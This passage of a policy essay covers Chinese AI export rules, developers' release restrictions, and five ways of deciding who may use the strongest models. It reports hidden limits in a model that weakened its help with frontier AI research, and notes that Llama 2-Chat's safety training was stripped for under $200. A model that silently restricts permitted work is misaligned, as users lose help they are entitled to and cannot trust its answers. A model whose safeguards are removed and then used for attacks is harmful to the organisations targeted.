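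The proposed licences would affect more models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. By October, four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold, but none was thought to have passed the computing threshold. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the proposal concerns models trained on "important data", a broad category of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked.

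Open-weight releases could continue under the draft. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promised automatic licences for work on open-source AI, so companies could proceed with exports once they had registered them. ChinaTalk noted that companies also had a reason to publish large models before the rules became final.

#### What the companies have done

Some Chinese developers restricted their models before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of the latest version of its main Qwen model, so nobody could download the full version.

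The draft ban may have encouraged these decisions, but probably wasn't the only reason. In August, two months before the draft, Z.AI had already carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who can't download a model have to use it through a hosted service.

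DeepSeek set out its release conditions in the most detail. In a policy released on 3 December, it said it would assess each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to Inc. Russia, the policy has three levels. A model that is weaker than the best open models in an area can be released after standard checks. One that matches or beats them, but trails the best closed models, also needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the best closed ones in any area, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if it can show a sufficient margin of safety. Otherwise it may delay the release, limit some abilities or publish a different version.

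Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will test models intended for download without the filters it runs on its website, because those filters don't come with the weights. This is sensible, since an attacker would also run the model without them. DeepSeek will also approve downloads separately from online access, so customers might be able to use a model online that they can't download.

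Like the proposed jailbreak scales, the levels have the weakness of depending on what competitors have released. If another company published the weights of a model better at hacking than one DeepSeek had withheld, DeepSeek's model would fall into the lowest level for cyberattacks, even though it could do as much damage as before.

Outsiders may also struggle to check DeepSeek's decisions, because the company only has to document the safety margin internally. Chinese developers have a poor record of publishing safety results. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found such results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

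| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before export of the 40 listed technologies | In force since 16 October | Companies must report covered exports, including unfinished ones |
| Ban on exporting AI for malicious code | Draft, with a month for public comment | Would prohibit such exports |
| Licences for the largest or leading models | Draft | Would require permission, automatic in some open-source cases |
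| Reduced cyber functions in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Company decisions | Make the models less useful for attacks |
| Withheld weights of the latest Qwen model | Company decision | Prevents downloads of the full version |
| DeepSeek's conditions for downloads | Company policy | Had not closed any particular model by 4 December |

#### What would change if these limits hold

Attackers would have to wait longer for a downloadable model as good as the best closed ones, so the head start could grow beyond the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July. The gain would be limited because nobody can recall models that are already public, and users might restore some of the abilities a developer removed by retraining a downloaded model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training was a good compromise but could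 not remove the risk completely.

Foreign defenders would also lose some capability. The Portuguese water company could keep using Kimi K3 through a shared computing centre, but a newer Chinese model might refuse or fail to show whether an intruder could reach its pumps. Recent Chinese models are reportedly better at defence, so they could still help the company repair flaws. For a full penetration test, it would need a stronger model, which would probably be American and require approval from both the developer and the US government.

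## Who should decide who gets access?

Nobody planned the current system for choosing who may use the strongest models. Developers vet applicants under policies they wrote, and American officials intervene through export controls, private requests and, for Anthropic's top tier, joint reviews. Applicants may be rejected without learning who objected or why.

Proposals for a better system fall into five main types. The developer could decide, officials could decide case by case, a law could set criteria and a right of appeal, everyone who can prove their identity could get access, or the developer could publish the model for anyone to download. Few people support only one of these options, and OpenAI and Anthropic each support a mixture.

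### Where the idea came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described an alternative to publishing a potentially harmful model or keeping it private. The developer runs the model on its own computers and users send it requests over the internet, so they can use the model without getting a copy of the file.

Shevlane used the chatbot DialoGPT to show why releasing only part of the software doesn't work. Its makers at Microsoft worried that it would give offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers has much finer control. It can check who its users are, forbid some uses, watch for violations and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

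Two kinds of control make this possible. Use controls limit who may use a model and for what, while modification and reproduction controls stop people from removing those limits or building their own copy. Developers can apply use controls outside the model. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can leave the medical knowledge in and turn away applicants who plan to use it that way. Anthropic and OpenAI now do much the same with hacking skills.

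Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing harm. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, later put more weight on helping defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report. They meant the gap between what defenders and attackers can do with AI, which they wanted to make as large as possible in defenders' favor. That requires both keeping a model away from attackers and getting it to defenders who can use it.

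Under the 2025 proposal, developers would actively promote weaker models, vet the users of stronger ones, and deny the most dangerous ones to everyone except a few selected defenders. The proposal also suggested a rapid response force of organisations central to the software supply chain, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Project Glasswing partners.

Neither proposal settled who should be in charge. IAPS wrote its 2025 guidance for developers, and its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* gives the government a supporting role that includes evaluating models. Shevlane thought governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access.

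### The developer decides

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Letting developers choose has practical advantages, because they know their models best, can approve or remove a user quickly, and can change the rules when they learn something new. OpenAI's June blueprint would also leave deployment decisions to developers, after a compulsory government test. But OpenAI wants governments to set the rules around those decisions, because it thinks no single company or interest group should control the pace of AI.

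Shevlane raised the objection that his own idea concentrates power in companies that may have a commercial interest in the outcome and may not have to account for their choices. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that firms have become "de facto gatekeepers" that must innovate, compete abroad, protect national security and enforce vague public policies all at once. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that regulation should never come from industry, just as a sport has to keep its referees separate from its players.

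Shevlane answered that a company can run the checks without writing the rules. A shop, for example, decides whether to sell alcohol to a customer, but the law sets the drinking age. This is a good defence of letting developers carry out access decisions, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the criteria, as they mostly do now.

#### Customers, investors and rivals

When a developer chooses who gets access, it can have several commercial ties to the same company. Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's investor, supplier, competitor and Glasswing partner. Google was also a partner, although it develops rival models and now runs its own access programme, so Anthropic did not simply shut out its competitors.

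Access decisions can be biased in less obvious ways. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing partners, so a smaller security firm without Mythos had to compete with them using weaker tools, however carefully Anthropic had chosen its partners. Anthropic may also find it easier to trust a company it already does business with, because it knows the staff and has seen how they handle data. That is a sensible reason to pick a partner, but it disadvantages other companies much as favouritism would.

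The conflict is hardest to judge when a safety rule also hampers rivals. In June, for example, Anthropic apologised for hidden limits in Fable 5 that weakened the model's help with developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company promised to make the limits visible, though Willison would have preferred it to drop them. Anthropic has a safety argument, since it counts automated AI research among the main catastrophic risks. But its competitors are among the people most likely to make such requests, so outsiders can't tell from the rule which motive mattered more.

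An outside auditor could look for bias by comparing similar applicants. Suppose a developer approved 90% of the qualified applicants that already had large contracts with it, but only 50% of equally qualified applicants that didn't. The developer would need to explain that gap. The auditor would need to see refused applications as well as approved ones, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish figures on refusals.

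### Officials decide case by case

The Trump administration has acted on this answer more than it has argued for it. For example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June partly restored access to Mythos 5. Reddie reports that an annex listed the organisations that could use the model without a licence, along with their foreign employees.

Officials have access to classified intelligence, which may show that an applicant is a front for a foreign military. OpenAI accepts in its blueprint that no private company can replicate this access. Unlike Anthropic's managers, officials also answer to voters, at least indirectly.

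The Cato Institute considers this kind of discretion dangerous under any president. No specific statute or set of criteria governs when the executive may remove a model from the market, and the executive doesn't have to publish its reasons, so the public has to take its word that a model is unsafe. Cato expects this to encourage cronyism. It also worries about politically motivated bans on First Amendment grounds, because the amendment protects much of what people use AI to express.

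Events in June partly support the worry about cronyism. Axios notes that Bessent, who received Amazon's complaint about Fable 5, was already close to the Mythos rollout because large banks planned to use the model. A company without such a contact might not have got a hearing so quickly.

Emergencies are the best argument for official discretion, because there is no time for a hearing and some of the evidence has to stay secret. If officials learn that an approved company works for a foreign intelligence service, they should be able to cut it off the same day. But this justifies only a temporary suspension. If a ban lasts for months, a judge or an independent inspector has time to read the evidence in private and decide whether it justifies the ban.

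### A law sets the criteria

On 10 June, two days before the export control letter arrived, Anthropic proposed a law on the most powerful models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

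Anthropic applied the same standard to the letter itself, objecting in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had not followed a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The proposal limits the government's power in several ways. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that accompanied the essay, the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The full framework also calls for an agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards to limit the agency's discretion.

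Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, the tester could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats whether the tester should have that power as the central question about OpenAI's plan, and calls Anthropic's answer sharply different. It also points out that most of what OpenAI's system would need doesn't exist yet, including agreed thresholds and institutions able to assess the models. Their absence would matter even more under Anthropic's plan, because an unreliable test does more damage if it can stop a release.

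Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, also wants a technically capable agency. Rather than checking models before release, she would prefer the agency to assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whether or not the company plans to sell them. She told Axios that companies have strong reasons to launch quickly, so they would press any tester to rush a pre-release check.

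In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected Anthropic's plan to draw new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance. The plan's size thresholds partly address this concern, since the law would exempt a startup that earns $20 million from AI and spends $100 million on research. But the startup would still be exempt if it trained a dangerous model cheaply.

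Congress may not want a law this strict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* examined state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. If Congress acts like the states, it is more likely to pass something close to OpenAI's version.

Both companies' plans mainly cover whether a developer may release a model, and contain little about who may use a restricted one. Even if Congress passed either plan in full, Anthropic could still reject an applicant for Mythos without explaining why.

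### Everyone who proves their identity gets in

OpenAI came close to this answer in April, when it argued against giving the best tools only to a few selected organisations. A simple rule leaves less room for favouritism and gives many more defenders access. Wide access also makes it easier to check what a developer claims about its model. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support some restrictions, concede that limiting a model to a few users makes such claims hard to verify and divides people into "AI haves and have-nots".

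However, a passport doesn't show what someone intends to do. A criminal with no record would pass the check, and an attacker could take over an approved user's account. Supporters can respond that identified users have more to lose, and that the developer can trace them, monitor them and remove them. This should deter many ordinary criminals, but it will do less to deter a foreign intelligence officer, who can get a genuine passport in a false name and doesn't expect to be arrested. OpenAI seems to accept these limits, since it asks for much more than an identity document before it loosens the safeguards on its strongest models.

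Ee and Kraprayoon argue that permission to use a model does little for hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run critical systems but can't compete with banks for security staff. This objection applies to OpenAI's wide programme as well as Anthropic's narrow one. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed effort to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call for a federal differential access programme because they consider the companies' own programmes important but too limited in scope.

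Identity checks would remove one obstacle for the small water utility in the earlier example, but the largest is probably that it has only one IT employee.

### Developers publish their models

The last answer is to have no gatekeeper. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open models. Users of an open-weight model can run it privately, adapt it to a neglected language or field, and examine it without the developer's permission. Pesoli and colleagues think defenders can use both open and closed models, but argue that it isn't safe to rely on a handful of frontier companies for access, price, independence and the ability to inspect a model.

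Toh and Jain, who write for the SAFE AI Foundation, oppose open release for the strongest models because developers can't control downloaded copies. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about the modified versions that people will run.

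Shevlane also doubted that publishing a model spreads power as widely as supporters of publication hope. Someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others use it. Powerful organisations may also benefit most. He pointed out that an employer can use AI to monitor its staff, who can't use the same system to monitor their boss.

The main reply is that somebody will publish a comparable model anyway, so one company's restraint only delays access. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Toh and Jain agree that some weights will leak and some developers will publish regardless, and claim only that restrictions would make this rarer and more expensive. That could still lengthen the defenders' head start.

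Export law currently restricts open models less than closed ones. Reddie notes that published weights have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them. The government has therefore applied export controls to a model that its developer could monitor and switch off, while leaving models that nobody can withdraw largely unrestricted.

### Matching the answer to the model

One way to combine these answers is to give everyone access to weaker models and restrict only the strongest, as IAPS proposed in 2025. Toh and Jain propose a similar system with three tiers, but they would put regulators in charge instead of developers. The first tier is for learning, with weaker models that anyone could use anonymously or download. The second is for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. The third is for models at or near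 the frontier, which only vetted organisations and researchers could use, through a service that records what they do.

A regulator would score each system on four things: its capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest score decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

Suppose a university offers students a small AI agent for practising network defence. The model is weak and the purpose is education, so three of its scores are 1. But the agent works for hours with authority to act on outside systems, so its autonomy score is 3. The highest score determines the tier, so the agent goes into the top tier even though its average score is 1.5.

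This rule stops a developer from using good scores to offset a dangerous one. It is also blunt, because one high score can keep a weak model from the people it was built for. The university would probably have to restrict what the agent can do and then reapply.

Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify the tiers. An international body would publish common criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's technical rules. Shevlane had suggested a central service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. It would also help small laboratories that can't afford to build their own access systems. Toh and Jain admit that their plan would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that it depends on tests and institutions that are still immature.

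### How the five answers compare

The entries in this table are judgements, and several depend on how well somebody designs the system.

| | Developer decides | Officials decide case by case | Law sets criteria | Verified identity | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Very fast in an emergency, unpredictable otherwise | Slow to pass; later decisions can have deadlines | Fast once the checks exist | Immediate, but irreversible |
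| Technical knowledge | Knows the model best | Knows most about foreign threats | Depends on the agency's staff and budget | Easy to check identity, harder to spot misuse | Anyone can study the model |
| Accountability | Mainly to owners and customers | To voters, but weak if the reasons stay secret | Strong if courts can review decisions | Clear rule, though the company applies it | Nobody answers for most later uses |
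| Fairness to small defenders | Poor if large partners come first | Poor for those without contacts | Good if applicants get enforceable rights | Good in principle, but many lack staff | Good for those with the skills and computers |
| Effect on competition | Can favour partners and hinder rivals | Can favour well-connected firms | Can favour large firms unless small ones are exempt | Lets more security firms compete | Makes it easiest for new firms to build products |
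| Resistance to political misuse | Moderate, since officials can threaten the company | Weak | Strong if the agency and courts are independent | Moderate, since officials can order exclusions | Strong after release, weaker before it |

A law seems the best option for ensuring accountability and preventing political misuse, but only if it includes safeguards that Congress might leave out. A statute that let an official ban any model that seemed dangerous, without publishing reasons or allowing an appeal, would have most of the faults of the current system and be harder to change.

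### A researcher in Nairobi

Suppose a freelance security researcher in Nairobi finds what looks like a flaw in open-source software that clinics use to accept mobile payments. She wants to use a restricted model to write an exploit, to show the maintainers how serious the flaw is. She applies for access and is turned down.

If the developer decides, the applicant gets an explanation only if the company's own policy or a contract promises one, and only the company can reverse the decision. She might be refused because she works alone, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes generally reserve this kind of work for organisations. Her best remedy is to try another developer, which works a little like an appeal if that company uses different criteria.

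She is worse off when officials decide case by case. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic and exempted named organisations, so any explanation would go to the company, not to her. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access in June. She could ask her government to raise the matter in Washington, as Japan did for its banks, but Kenya may have less influence. Also in June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most of the world had no access to these capabilities. An American court could in theory overturn the decision, but a foreign freelancer would probably struggle to challenge a letter sent to somebody else.

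The right law might help applicants whom a developer has rejected. Under Anthropic's plan, judicial safeguards would limit what an agency could do to a developer, but the company's summary includes no such protection for rejected applicants. Toh and Jain would have regulators publish the conditions for each tier, but their proposal doesn't include an appeal. To protect a rejected applicant, a law would have to make the developer name the published criterion the applicant failed, and let an independent reviewer reverse the decision by a deadline. It would also have to cover applicants abroad.

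Developers could fairly object to giving full reasons, because a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to pass next time. The law could address this by requiring the developer to tell the applicant which criterion she failed, but show the evidence only to the reviewer. For instance, if the developer couldn't confirm her identity, she could send another document. If the developer suspected her of working for a criminal group, the reviewer could examine the evidence without revealing its source.

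Under an identity rule, an applicant with Kenyan identity documents should get access unless she fails the identity check or has broken the rules before. She could dispute either reason with evidence, but the developer would make the final decision unless someone outside the developer could review it. The rule could also be unfair to her if the company that checks documents doesn't accept Kenyan ones.

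An individual can use an open model without anyone's approval, so no one has to justify a refusal to her. But to run one of the largest open models, she would have to rent computing power from a cloud company, which could also turn her away.

### Facts and legitimacy

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Supporters of wide access tend to think that attackers will soon have similar models whatever anyone does, while supporters of narrow access tend to think that delaying attackers briefly can prevent serious harm. People also disagree about how many criminals an identity check would stop, and whether a government agency could hire enough experts. Audits and experience could narrow these differences.

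Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose an audit found that in two years Anthropic had never admitted an attacker or refused a deserving defender. Someone who worried only about bad decisions should then be happy to leave Anthropic in charge, but someone who believes a private company has no right to decide which countries' hospitals get the best protection would still object. Leahy's position seems closer to the second view, because he told Axios that government should have the authority even though its current capabilities are limited.

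Cato's argument rests partly on a prediction and partly on a principle. Evidence could support or weaken the prediction that presidents will use their discretion to reward friends and punish critics. The principle is the rule of law, under which officials should have to follow known rules and explain themselves. A president who never gave reasons would violate it even if every decision were wise.

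The word "democratic" can make the two kinds of disagreement hard to tell apart. Shevlane pointed out that people use it both for technology that many people can use and for technology whose rules people make together. OpenAI has used it both ways, in April when it wanted to "democratize" cyber defence by giving tools to many more defenders, and in June when it proposed "democratic governance", with elected governments setting the rules. These aims can conflict. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can use it, but no government can enforce limits its voters want. Elected officials who restrict a model may shut out thousands of people who would have used it well.

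Democratic rules made in Washington solve only part of the problem for the researcher in Nairobi. She can't vote out the American officials who restrict a model, and she would have rights under an American law only if Congress granted them. An international body like the one Toh and Jain propose might give her country a say, but only if the American and Chinese governments agreed to follow its rules.
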